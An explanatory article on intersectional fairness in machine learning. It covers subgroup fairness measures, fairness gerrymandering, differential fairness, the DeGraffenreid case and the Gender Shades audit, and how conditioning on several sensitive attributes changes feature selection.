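# Intersectional fairness in machine learning: how considering several sensitive attributes at once changes fairness measurements and the features a model keeps

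## Sensitive attributes, subgroups and feature selection

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether systems that learn from data wrongly treat groups of people differently. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, and employers use them to sort job candidates. A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that should not unfairly influence these decisions. Intersectional fairness deals with several sensitive attributes at once.

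The simplest fairness check considers one sensitive attribute at a time. For example, an analyst compares racial groups across the whole population, then separately compares the sexes. This is a *single-attribute analysis*, which some papers call independent or marginal group fairness. It is still used. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a paper on the reproducibility of fairness audits, reports its audit results for race and sex on separate lines.

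An *intersectional subgroup* is the set of people who share the same value on each of several sensitive attributes, such as Black women or white men over sixty. Each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups. Two sexes and five racial categories make ten subgroups, and adding four age bands makes forty, some of which may contain very few people.

### Two measures of equal treatment

Suppose a lender receives 200 applications, and suppose (as no real lender can) that we know who would repay.

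| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 50 | 35 |
| Approved and would repay | 45 | 30 |

*Demographic parity* requires the rate of favourable predictions, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group a, where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the sensitive attribute. This lender approves 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, so it violates demographic parity by 15 percentage points. That difference is the *subgroup gap*. With more than two groups, analysts usually take the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

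*Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison only among people whose true outcome Y is favourable, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) must be the same for every a. Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves 45 of the 60 men and 30 of the 40 women. Both rates are 75 percent, so equal opportunity holds.

A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 men and 40 women, which satisfies equal opportunity but widens the demographic-parity gap to 20 points. This can be a reason to prefer equal opportunity, since it does not penalise correct predictions. However, the "true" outcomes may themselves result from unequal treatment. If women repay less often because employers underpay them, equal opportunity treats their lower repayment rate as a given. Equal opportunity is also hard to measure, because a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

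For intersectional subgroups, A in both formulas stands for a pair of attributes, such as (race, sex), and the comparison covers every combination of their values. A model can satisfy either criterion for race and for sex separately and still violate it for the pair.

### Why deleting race and sex is not enough

A model's *features* are its input variables, such as income, postcode or years in the current job. *Feature selection* means choosing which of them the model may use. Engineers often do this for reasons unrelated to fairness, because a model with fewer inputs needs less computation and is less likely to fit noise in the training data. But removing the race and sex columns from the data, the most obvious way to make a model fair, is also feature selection.

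A feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute is a *proxy* for it, and it stays in the data when the attribute's own column is removed. Suppose a lender's staff used to turn down Black applicants more often than equally solvent white ones, and the lender trains a model on those decisions with the race column removed. If Black and white families live in different districts, postcode predicts the old decisions, and training gives it weight. That weight may well be larger than it would have been with race in the data, because the model now uses postcode to predict some of what it would have predicted from race.

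Several weak proxies can also combine to give a strong indication of a person's group. Suppose two groups are equal in size and three features each match a person's group four times out of five, with unrelated errors. One feature gives odds of 4 to 1 on the person's group. When all three indicate the same group, as they do for about half of the people, the odds are 64 to 1.

Deleting every proxy would remove many features, because much about a person's life correlates with race or sex. Some of these features, such as income, also bear on the outcome in their own right. Feature selection therefore needs two tests. A *proxy test* checks whether a feature carries information about the sensitive attributes, and a *relevance test* checks whether it still carries information about the outcome once the sensitive attributes are known.

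The relevance test uses *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the best estimate of the other. In a primary school, children with bigger shoes read better because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age, shoe size does not help predict who reads well, so shoe size and reading ability are conditionally independent given age.

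*Conditional mutual information* measures this. I(Y;X|S) is the information, in bits, that X gives about Y when S is already known, and it is zero exactly when Y and X are conditionally independent given S. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.) Suppose half the pupils are young and half are older. Ten percent of the young ones and 90 percent of the older ones read fluently, the same percentages wear large shoes, and shoe size and reading are unrelated within each age group. Shoe size then gives about 0.32 bits of information about whether a child reads fluently, but none if the child's age is already known. If age were the sensitive attribute, shoe size would be a strong proxy for it with no relevance of its own, and so a good candidate for removal.

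The sensitive attribute S can represent race, sex, or both together, and this choice may change the result. In a 2025 experiment on census data, conditioning on race and sex together removed features that conditioning on either alone had kept.

### The argument from employment law

The argument for considering combinations of sensitive attributes is older than research on fairness in machine learning. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the essay that gave intersectionality its name, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that American courts, and much feminist and antiracist thought, used a "single-axis framework" in which discrimination happens along one category at a time.

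Her first example was a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977) sets out the facts, which were largely undisputed. Before 1970 the company's St. Louis plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. A recession followed, and in January 1974 the company cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, laying off the most recently hired workers first. About a quarter of the plant's workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman except the janitor.

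That layoff rule used only the date of hire, not race or sex, but it still picked out Black women almost perfectly because the plant had hired hardly any before 1970. The date of hire was presumably a weaker proxy for sex alone, because before 1970 the company had employed some women, none of them Black, in the room where it made seats and upholstery.

Accounts of what the courts decided differ, partly because there were two rulings. Judge Wangelin of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Missouri issued the first, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc.* (1976), on 4 May 1976. He would not let the plaintiffs sue as Black women because he thought this would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. They could claim "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". He rejected the sex claim on several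 grounds, including that General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, though Crenshaw pointed out that those women were white.

Some retellings add that the district judge took the employment of Black men as proof that there was no race discrimination. According to the Eighth Circuit, he thought the race claims were viable and wanted to consolidate them with a similar suit before another judge. When the other judge refused, he dismissed the race claims without prejudice, which left the plaintiffs free to file them again.

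The appeal court ruled on 15 July 1977. Judge Bright, who wrote the opinion, did not "subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. The court affirmed part of the judgment for reasons Wangelin had not addressed, citing two Supreme Court opinions issued after the parties submitted the appeal. It reversed and sent back another part. The refusal to combine race and sex is therefore the trial court's holding, although later writers sometimes attribute it to the appeal court. American judges had not settled on that view. Crenshaw cites a 1980 decision, *Jefferies*, in which another appeal court held that the statute does protect Black women.

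She objected that the 1976 ruling protected Black women only as far as their experience coincided with that of white women or of Black men. Wangelin had also worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", a worry with some merit in practice, since auditing forty subgroups is difficult. A second case in the essay, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* (1983), shows how hard it is to demonstrate a disparity in a small subgroup. The court confined the plaintiff to statistics on Black women, who were so few that two promotions would have brought them up to their expected share of supervisors.

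Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident may come from one direction or from several at once. She wrote that Black women sometimes meet the discrimination that white women meet, sometimes the kind that Black men meet, often the combined effect of both, and sometimes discrimination directed at Black women as such, which is more than the sum of the two. This last claim is the hardest to test with statistics, since a subgroup can have the worst rate merely because two separate disadvantages add up. She also doubted that just adding Black women to the existing framework would fix it, which is relevant to any method that treats intersectionality as only a matter of adding columns to a dataset.

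### The 2018 audit of face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, brought the idea into machine learning. They tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is female or male. Existing collections of test photographs were of little use for this. In one US government benchmark, only 4.4 percent of the subjects were darker-skinned women.

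So they built their own, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the share of women in parliament and for the range of skin colour. They labelled skin type instead of race, because racial categories shift from country to country and cover a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist settled each label on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the analysis counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the new set. The tests took place in April and May 2017, with these error rates in percent:

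| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which normally means the share of a label's predictions that are wrong. But the figures appear to be the share of each group's faces that the service misclassified, because the last four rates, weighted by subgroup size, average to the overall rate for Microsoft and IBM. For Face++, the weighted average is 9.2, slightly below the overall rate of 10.0.

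The single-attribute rows already show a problem, but they can mislead readers about which subgroups it affects. Face++ did much worse on darker faces than on lighter ones, yet it did better on darker men than on any other subgroup. Nearly all its errors on darker faces were on women.

Error rates for darker women were also higher than the sum of the skin-tone and gender disadvantages would predict. Microsoft's error rate was 0.0 percent for lighter men, 6.0 points higher for darker men and 1.7 points higher for lighter women. Adding these predicts 7.7 percent for darker women, but the actual rate was 20.8 percent. The same calculation predicts 5.9 percent for Face++, against an actual 34.5, and 18.8 percent for IBM, against an actual 34.7. This excess depends on the choice to add the disadvantages rather than multiply them. IBM's error rate was 40 times as high for darker men as for lighter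 men, and 40 times its rate for lighter women would be far above 100 percent, so its actual rate for darker women was lower than multiplying would predict.

Poorer photographs might have explained the pattern, because the African portraits were generally of lower resolution than the European ones and varied more in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa's 437 members alone, whose portraits were of comparable quality. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women and nobody else. The zero for lighter-skinned women is weak evidence because there were only about 27 of them, but the rate for darker women is based on about 150 people, and the other two services again had error rates above 30 percent for darker women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause, since it may be associated with face shapes,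 or with ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the training data. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, the vendors later updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women.

### Equal treatment and the choice of features

The audit measured the outputs of finished products. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that intersectional error analysis could also inform feature selection, which concerns a model's inputs. To check whether a model treats subgroups alike, an auditor needs its predictions, the sensitive attributes and, for equal opportunity, the true outcomes, but doesn't need to know how the model works. Researchers can consider which features a model should keep before any model exists, by measuring how each feature relates to the outcome and to the sensitive attributes.

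A lender might keep only income and existing debt, which help predict repayment even when race and sex are known, and still approve Black women less often than white men because their incomes are lower. Another lender might use postcode and set a separate cut-off for each subgroup so that approval rates match. Its decisions would then satisfy demographic parity for every subgroup, even though the model still uses postcode as a proxy for race.

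## Why fairness by race and by sex does not ensure fairness for both together

Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, 100 for each combination of two races and two sexes. It approves every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

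The lender approves 50 percent of applicants in each group: Black, white, male and female. Analyzing race or sex alone therefore shows no gap. But when race and sex are combined, the approval rate is 100 percent in some subgroups and 0 percent in others, which is the largest possible gap.

This checkerboard example comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017). It can also satisfy equal opportunity by sex and by race separately. If half of each subgroup would repay, the lender approves 50 of the 100 people who would repay in each sex and in each race. Yet it approves all the Black men who would repay and none of the Black women who would.

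No real lender decides like this, and real subgroups are seldom equal in size, but the problem doesn't depend on either feature. Count how many more or fewer approvals each subgroup gets than it would at the lender's overall rate. If Black and white applicants are to have equal rates, a surplus for Black men has to cancel a deficit for Black women. If men and women are to have equal rates, it also has to cancel a deficit for white men. With two races and two sexes, the surplus or deficit is therefore the same number of people in all four subgroups. The same number of people is a larger share of a small subgroup, so the smallest subgroups can have the most extreme rates. Here is an example with 1,000 applicants and a surplus or deficit of 50:

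| Subgroup | Applicants | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 150 | 37.5% |
| White women | 400 | 250 | 62.5% |
| Black men | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Black women | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Both races and both sexes again have approval rates of exactly 50 percent. Such disparities can be hidden in more ways when there are more categories. Two sexes and two races allow one independent pattern of surpluses and deficits that cancel out within each race and each sex, while two sexes and five races allow four.

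### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns and colleagues use the term *fairness gerrymandering* for cases where a classifier looks fair on each separate group but badly violates the same criterion on subgroups that combine the attributes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) explains that the name refers to drawing electoral districts to secure a chosen result. The analogy is loose, because gerrymandering moves the boundaries around voters, whereas here the groups are fixed and the approvals move between them.

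The word also suggests intent, but Kearns and colleagues include inadvertent cases. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) gives an example of how one can arise. In its example population, three unrelated yes-or-no attributes are each present in half the people, and each makes a favourable true outcome more likely. Yang and colleagues work out the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity for each attribute separately, and the most accurate one that satisfies it for all eight subgroups. The figures are percentages of people with a favourable outcome or prediction.

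| Attributes present | True outcome | Parity for each attribute | Parity for all subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 86.4 | 46.4 | 38.4 |
| Two | 57.6 | 57.6 | 38.4 |
| One | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| None | 25.6 | 65.6 | 38.4 |

Parity for each attribute requires wrong predictions for 10 percent of people, while parity for all subgroups requires them for 14.8 percent. The predictor with parity for each attribute makes fewer errors because it changes predictions only for people with all three attributes or none. Rejecting someone who has all three lowers the acceptance rates of three groups, so one error helps to close three gaps. An optimiser that minimises error will find this solution even if nobody intends it.

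In this example, the single-attribute constraints narrowed the subgroup gap from 60.8 points in the true outcomes to 27.2 points in the predictions. But they also moved people with none of the attributes from the lowest rate of favourable outcomes to the highest rate of favourable predictions.

Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine learning methods produced violations of this kind on real datasets. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that common fairness algorithms often satisfied single-attribute constraints while substantially violating fairness for intersectional subgroups. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) reports gaps for each attribute separately and warns that closing all of them does not limit the gap between subgroups in true positive rates, which equal opportunity compares.

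Requiring equal rates for every conceivable set of people would be impossible, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues instead fix a collection of subgroups in advance, defined by the sensitive attributes. For demographic parity, every subgroup g in the collection has to satisfy

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ,

where P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. They also designed an algorithm that trains models under this constraint.

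Weighting by size can greatly lower a small subgroup's score. In the lender's first table, every subgroup scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. In the second table, Black women score 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, although the lender still rejects all of them. White men, 37.5 percent of whom get a loan, also score 0.05. Kearns and colleagues chose the weighting because the rates of small subgroups are hard to estimate.

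### Why subgroup fairness does ensure single-attribute fairness

The implication does hold in the other direction. Yang and colleagues proved that fairness for all intersectional subgroups guarantees fairness for each attribute separately, under common criteria such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. The argument rests on averages. The approval rate for women is

P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = Σ P(race = r | woman) × P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, race = r),

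summed over the races r. This is an average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, weighted by each race's share of women. An average can't be lower than its lowest component or higher than its highest. If every subgroup's rate is between 60 and 65 percent, the rates for women, men and each race are in that range too, and no single-attribute gap can exceed 5 points.

The same argument applies to equal opportunity, except that the weights are the racial shares among women who would repay. Yang and colleagues state the result for any measure of violation that is *quasiconvex*, meaning that its value at an average is never greater than its largest value at the points being averaged. *Intersectional Fairness* (Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama, 2023) gives a simpler proof that uses only weighted averages and covers both differences and ratios of rates. The paper also extends the proof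 to other measures, including accuracy, precision and false positive rates.

A model that is fair by race and by sex can still be unfair to subgroups defined by both, because a group's average rate doesn't determine the rates of its subgroups. If women are divided into two equally sized racial subgroups, a rate of 50 percent for women may come from 50 percent in each, or from 100 percent in one and 0 in the other.

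Averages can also hide which group is worse off. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, show this with an invented university whose admission figures they adapted from data on kidney stone treatments:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
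| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

Within each race, applicants of gender A have a higher admission rate than those of the other gender. Overall they have a lower rate, because most of them belong to race 2, which has lower rates for both genders. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Someone who looked only at the totals for gender would conclude that the university disadvantages gender A. The gap is 4.6 points by gender and 16.2 points by race, both smaller than the 24.4 points between the best-off and worst-off subgroups, as follows from the averaging argument.

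The guarantee can fail when the measure weights subgroups by size. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives an example in which the measure of Kearns and colleagues, applied to four subgroups, leaves a gap of 40 points on one attribute. This can easily happen when an attribute is rare. Suppose 2 percent of a lender's applicants are disabled, half of them men and half women, and their approval rate is 40 percentage points lower than that of other applicants. Each disabled subgroup is 1 percent of the population, so its weighted violation is only about 0.004. Adding disabled people as a whole to the list of groups would only double that figure.

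### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues proposed a measure that compares ratios of rates instead of differences and does not weight groups by size. They started from the 80 percent rule, an American guideline on discrimination. Under this rule, a disadvantaged group getting a favourable outcome at less than 80 percent of an advantaged group's rate is evidence of adverse impact.

A model is *ε-differentially fair* if, for every outcome y and any two subgroups s and s′ that occur in the population,

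e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s) / P(Ŷ = y | s′) ≤ e^ε.

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the model's score. A score of zero means all subgroups have equal rates, and a score of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means some outcome is twice as likely for one subgroup as for another. The 80 percent rule corresponds to a score of 0.22. The definition is adapted from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what published results reveal about individuals. Here a small ε limits how much a decision reveals about a person's race and sex.

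For the checkerboard, ε is 0 for race alone and for sex alone, since each ratio is 50 to 50. For race and sex together, the ratio is 100 to 0, so no finite ε is large enough. Suppose the lender instead approved 75 percent of the two favoured subgroups and 25 percent of the others. The single-attribute scores would still be 0, but the joint score would be ln 3, or about 1.10.

Because zero counts are common in small samples, Foulds and colleagues also define a smoothed estimate of ε, which adds a constant to each count. With a constant of 1, the original checkerboard has estimated approval rates of 101/102 and 1/102, and ε is ln 101, or about 4.6. With 1,000 people in each subgroup instead of 100, ε would be about 6.9 under the same lending policy. When a subgroup has no approvals, the smoothed estimate depends heavily on the sample size and the constant.

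The definition also covers unfavourable outcomes, which can have the largest effect on the score. At the invented university, the best-off subgroup is 1.35 times as likely as the worst-off to be admitted, but the worst-off is 4.5 times as likely as the best-off to be rejected. The gap in rejections makes ε 1.511 for race and gender together, compared with 0.867 for race alone and 0.233 for gender alone. The university passes the 80 percent rule, which applies only to admissions, for gender and for race separately, where the ratios of the lower admission rate to the higher are 0.94 and 0.82. It fails for the two together, because the ratio between the worst-off and best-off subgroups is 0.74.

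Foulds and colleagues prove that a model that is ε-differentially fair for a set of attributes is also ε-differentially fair for any subset of them. The proof uses the averaging argument again. Combining subgroups can't raise the highest rate or reduce the lowest, so the largest ratio can't grow. With three yes-or-no attributes, a bound for the eight smallest subgroups also covers the twelve groups that combine two attributes and the six that use only one. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues prove the same in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) for versions of the measure based on equal opportunity, false positive rates and the two together.

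Morina and colleagues also apply ratios to the data themselves. In a dataset from the 1994 US census, 30 percent of white men but only 6 percent of Black women had high incomes. The ratio is 5, so ε for the data is at least 1.6.

Foulds and colleagues object to weighting the earlier measure by group size because this discounts minorities, whom they think an intersectional definition should protect. In their example, a model gives a favourable prediction to 80 percent of a majority and 10 percent of a minority. Its ε is ln 8, about 2.1, whatever the minority's size. The weighted measure is 0.175 if the minority is half the population, but 0.033 if it is 5 percent. They do not reject the weighted measure as a notion of fairness, and it has a practical advantage because an unweighted score needs enough data on every subgroup.

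### Estimating subgroup unfairness from single attributes

With many attributes, some subgroups will have hardly any data. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 subgroups but only 20 single-attribute groups, whose rates are much easier to estimate. Molina and Loiseau (2022) asked how much the single-attribute rates reveal about the subgroups in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*. According to them, experiments in the 2019 follow-up by Kearns and colleagues found that single-attribute and subgroup unfairness were uncorrelated in some cases, correlated in others and sometimes equal.

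Molina and Loiseau define intersectional unfairness as the largest absolute log ratio between any two subgroups, over all outcomes. This is the smallest ε in the definition of differential fairness. They first derive an exact formula under two assumptions:

- The sensitive attributes are independent of one another in the population.
- They are also independent of one another among people who receive the same prediction.

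Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a prediction y for a subgroup with attribute values a₁, a₂ and so on:

P(Ŷ = y | a₁, a₂, …) = P(y) × [P(y | a₁) / P(y)] × [P(y | a₂) / P(y)] × …

Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants, with rates of 60 and 40 percent for two races of equal size and the same rates for the two sexes. If each attribute multiplies the overall rate by its own factor, 1.2 or 0.8, the four subgroups have approval rates of 72, 48, 48 and 32 percent. The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is 2.25, the product of the two single-attribute ratios of 1.5. Measured as the logarithm of this ratio, intersectional unfairness is 0.81, the sum of the two single-attribute scores of 0.405. Taking the larger of the two scores would underestimate it.

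This example applies the two assumptions only to approvals, a variant that Molina and Loiseau also describe. The assumptions are much more restrictive if they must hold for rejections as well. The same formula gives the best-off subgroup a rejection rate of 32 percent, but its approval rate is already 72 percent, and the two can't total more than 100 percent. For a yes-or-no prediction, both assumptions can hold for approvals and rejections only if at most one of the attributes is related to the prediction. Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that the assumptions are too strong to expect in practice.

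The checkerboard violates the second assumption. Race and sex are independent among the applicants, but every Black person the lender approves is a man. Molina and Loiseau use the softened version, with approval rates of 75 and 25 percent, as their counterexample. Its single-attribute scores sum to zero, but its intersectional unfairness is ln 3.

Their general bound drops the two assumptions and adds a penalty for dependence. For each person, let L be the logarithm of how common that person's combination of attributes is, divided by how common it would be if the attributes were independent. The average of L is the *total correlation*, an extension of mutual information to more than two variables. The bound uses its standard deviation σ, and the corresponding standard deviation σ_y when the frequencies are those among people with the same prediction. It combines them into

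s* = (σ^(2/3) + σ_y^(2/3))^(3/2).

The bound on unfairness is then

ε = (sum of the single-attribute scores) + 2√2 × s* / √δ,

where the sum is taken for the outcome that makes it largest. The bound doesn't cover every pair of subgroups. Imagine choosing a prediction at random, then two random people who received it, and comparing how often their subgroups receive that prediction. The log ratio exceeds ε in at most a share δ of such comparisons.

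This relaxation lets an auditor disregard very small subgroups, but the auditor may then also miss a checkerboard pattern. If the lender approves two subgroups at 95 percent and the other two at 5 percent, nearly all approved people come from the favoured subgroups and nearly all rejected people from the others. Two people who receive the same decision therefore come from subgroups with different approval rates only 9.5 percent of the time. With δ set at 0.1, the lender counts as perfectly fair, although it approves some subgroups 19 times as often as others.

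The penalty for dependence also grows quickly. With δ at 0.1, the bound adds 8.9 times s* to the sum of the single-attribute scores. In the 75-and-25-percent checkerboard, σ is 0 and σ_y is about 0.48, so the bound is about 4.3. That allows a ratio of about 70 between subgroup rates, while the actual ratio is 3.

Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on 1990 US census data covering 2,458,285 people. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict poverty. They assembled about 100 sets of eight sensitive attributes, including sex, Hispanic origin and not speaking English at home, and selected twelve sets with varying levels of unfairness and dependence. In each set, every subgroup had to include both people predicted to be poor and people predicted not to be, because otherwise there would be no finite true value to compare the estimates with. The test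 therefore left out the sparsest cases, where an auditor would most need an estimate.

The bounds were loose, and Molina and Loiseau call them "not very effective". The sum of the single-attribute scores is an approximation with no guarantee, but on average it was reasonably close to the true intersectional unfairness. In samples of 100 to 2,000 people, it also settled near its final value much faster than the smoothed estimate of differential fairness, which depended strongly on the smoothing constant.

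The sum works well only if the disparities appear in the single-attribute rates. Molina and Loiseau also generated artificial populations with ten attributes and random probabilities. In these populations, each single-attribute rate is an average over 512 subgroups, so all the rates are close to 50 percent and the sum is close to zero, however much the subgroups differ.

A partial remedy is to treat some attributes jointly. Molina and Loiseau's procedure starts with each attribute in its own block and repeatedly merges the two blocks whose merger gives the smallest s*, as long as every combination within a block still has data for each prediction. It then adds up the blocks' scores. This improved the approximation on the census data, and with unlimited data the result converges to the true intersectional unfairness. An auditor with too little data to examine eight attributes together may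 still have enough to examine race and sex as a pair, which would reveal the checkerboard.

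## How conditioning on two attributes changes a feature's relevance

The choice between single attributes and combinations also matters before training, when an engineer decides which features to keep. A feature X is relevant if it gives information about the outcome Y once the sensitive attributes S are known, written I(Y;X|S) > 0. It is a proxy if it gives information about S, written I(X;S) > 0. Ideally, a feature is relevant without being a proxy.

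Let A and B be two sensitive attributes, such as race and sex. In the proxy test, using both together can only reveal more. This follows from the *chain rule* for mutual information, which adds up what X tells about A and what it then tells about B:

I(X;A,B) = I(X;A) + I(X;B|A).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so a proxy for race alone or sex alone is also a proxy for race and sex together. But a feature can be relevant given race alone and irrelevant given race and sex, or the other way round.

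### Overlap and synergy

The chain rule also explains why relevance can change in either direction. Suppose an analyst knows A and then learns both X and B. The total information gained about Y is the same whichever comes first:

I(Y;X|A) + I(Y;B|X,A) = I(Y;B|A) + I(Y;X|A,B).

Rearranging this gives the effect of adding B to the relevance test:

I(Y;X|A,B) − I(Y;X|A) = I(Y;B|X,A) − I(Y;B|A).

The left side is the change in the relevance of X. The right side is the change in how much information B gives about Y once the analyst knows X. Suppose A is race, B is sex, X is income and Y is repayment. If sex predicts repayment mainly because women earn less, sex becomes less informative once the lender knows income. Income's relevance then falls by the same amount when the lender adds sex to race.

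This is a case of *overlap*, which is information about Y that an analyst could get from either X or B. *Synergy* is information about Y that only the two together provide. Conditioning on B removes the overlap from the relevance of X, because the analyst already has that information, and adds the synergy, because the analyst can now combine X with B. The relevance of X therefore changes by the synergy minus the overlap.

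*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) gives examples in which the target is race. Zip code and county overlap because both may indicate a person's race. The digits of a zip code can be synergistic because each digit alone may reveal nothing about race, even though the whole code reveals a lot.

Williams and Beer (2010) formalised these ideas in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* by dividing the information that two variables give about a third into overlap, synergy and a unique part for each variable, none of which can be negative. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021) applied the decomposition to feature selection in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*. A feature's information about the outcome is its unique part plus the overlap, and conditioning on the other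 variable removes the overlap and adds the synergy.

The identity gives only the difference between synergy and overlap. In one of Williams and Beer's examples, each is half a bit, so conditioning seems to have no effect. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains that measuring them separately requires a definition that classical information theory does not supply. Researchers have proposed several. An engineer can choose features without such a definition, because the relevance test needs only I(Y;X|A,B).

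Real data can contain a lot of both synergy and overlap. Varley and Kaminski (2022) analysed a decade of US census survey data in *Untangling Synergistic Effects of Intersecting Social Identities with Partial Information Decomposition*. Among Black and white full-time workers, race and sex together gave 0.057 bits of information about a person's income band. About 51 percent of this was synergy and 42 percent overlap. Because the overlap offset most of the synergy, learning race made sex only about 0.005 bits more informative about income.

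One part of that result follows from the method. The chain rule has a second form, which comes from exchanging the roles of X and Y:

I(Y;X|A,B) − I(Y;X|A) = I(X;B|Y,A) − I(X;B|A).

Varley and Kaminski resampled their data to make the four subgroups the same size, which made race and sex independent. The subtracted term is therefore zero, so synergy could not have been smaller than overlap.

This second form also shows that adding B can reduce the relevance of X by at most I(X;B|A), the information that X gives about B among people with the same A. A feature can therefore lose relevance when the analyst adds sex only if it is a proxy for sex within at least one race. If income were unrelated to sex within each race, for example, adding sex could not make income less relevant.

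### Four examples

In the following examples, A, B and any other inputs are independent fair coin flips. AND equals 1 when both inputs are 1, and XOR equals 1 when exactly one input is 1. Information is measured in bits.

| | Relevance given A | Given B | Given both | Information about A | About B | About both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = Y = A AND B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
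| Y = X XOR A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = Y = A XOR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = U, X = (U, A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### A feature that only joint conditioning drops

Let A = 1 for Black applicants and B = 1 for women, so that A AND B equals 1 only for Black women. Suppose a company's recruiters used to reject Black women and nobody else, and Y records these rejections. The feature X also equals 1 only for Black women.

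If the analyst knows that an applicant is white, Y must be 0 and X adds no information. If the applicant is Black, Y depends on sex, and X provides the 1 bit needed to determine it. X therefore provides 0.5 bits on average when race is known, and the same calculation applies to sex. Race and sex together determine Y, so X adds nothing once both are known. The analyst would therefore keep X when conditioning on either attribute alone but drop it when conditioning on both.

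The identity gives the same answer. Given race, sex provides 0.5 bits about Y, but it adds nothing once X is also known, because X already reveals Y. The change in relevance is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, all of it due to overlap.

A plausible feature of this kind is a CV entry for membership of a historically Black sorority. Even if only half of the Black women list a membership and nobody else does, the entry provides about 0.16 bits of information about the recruiters' decisions given race alone or sex alone, and none given both. An analyst who conditioned only on race would find that the entry helps to predict which Black applicants the recruiters rejected, and might mistake it for a legitimate qualification when it helps only because it identifies women.

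In ordinary feature selection, dropping a feature that overlaps with variables already chosen has little effect on accuracy, because the model still has those variables. Wollstadt and colleagues recommend conditional mutual information partly for this reason. But when those variables are race and sex, the engineer usually withholds them from the model, so dropping X can make it less accurate. In the AND example, a model with X predicts every outcome correctly. With no inputs, the best a model can do is predict 0 for everyone, which is wrong for a quarter of applicants.

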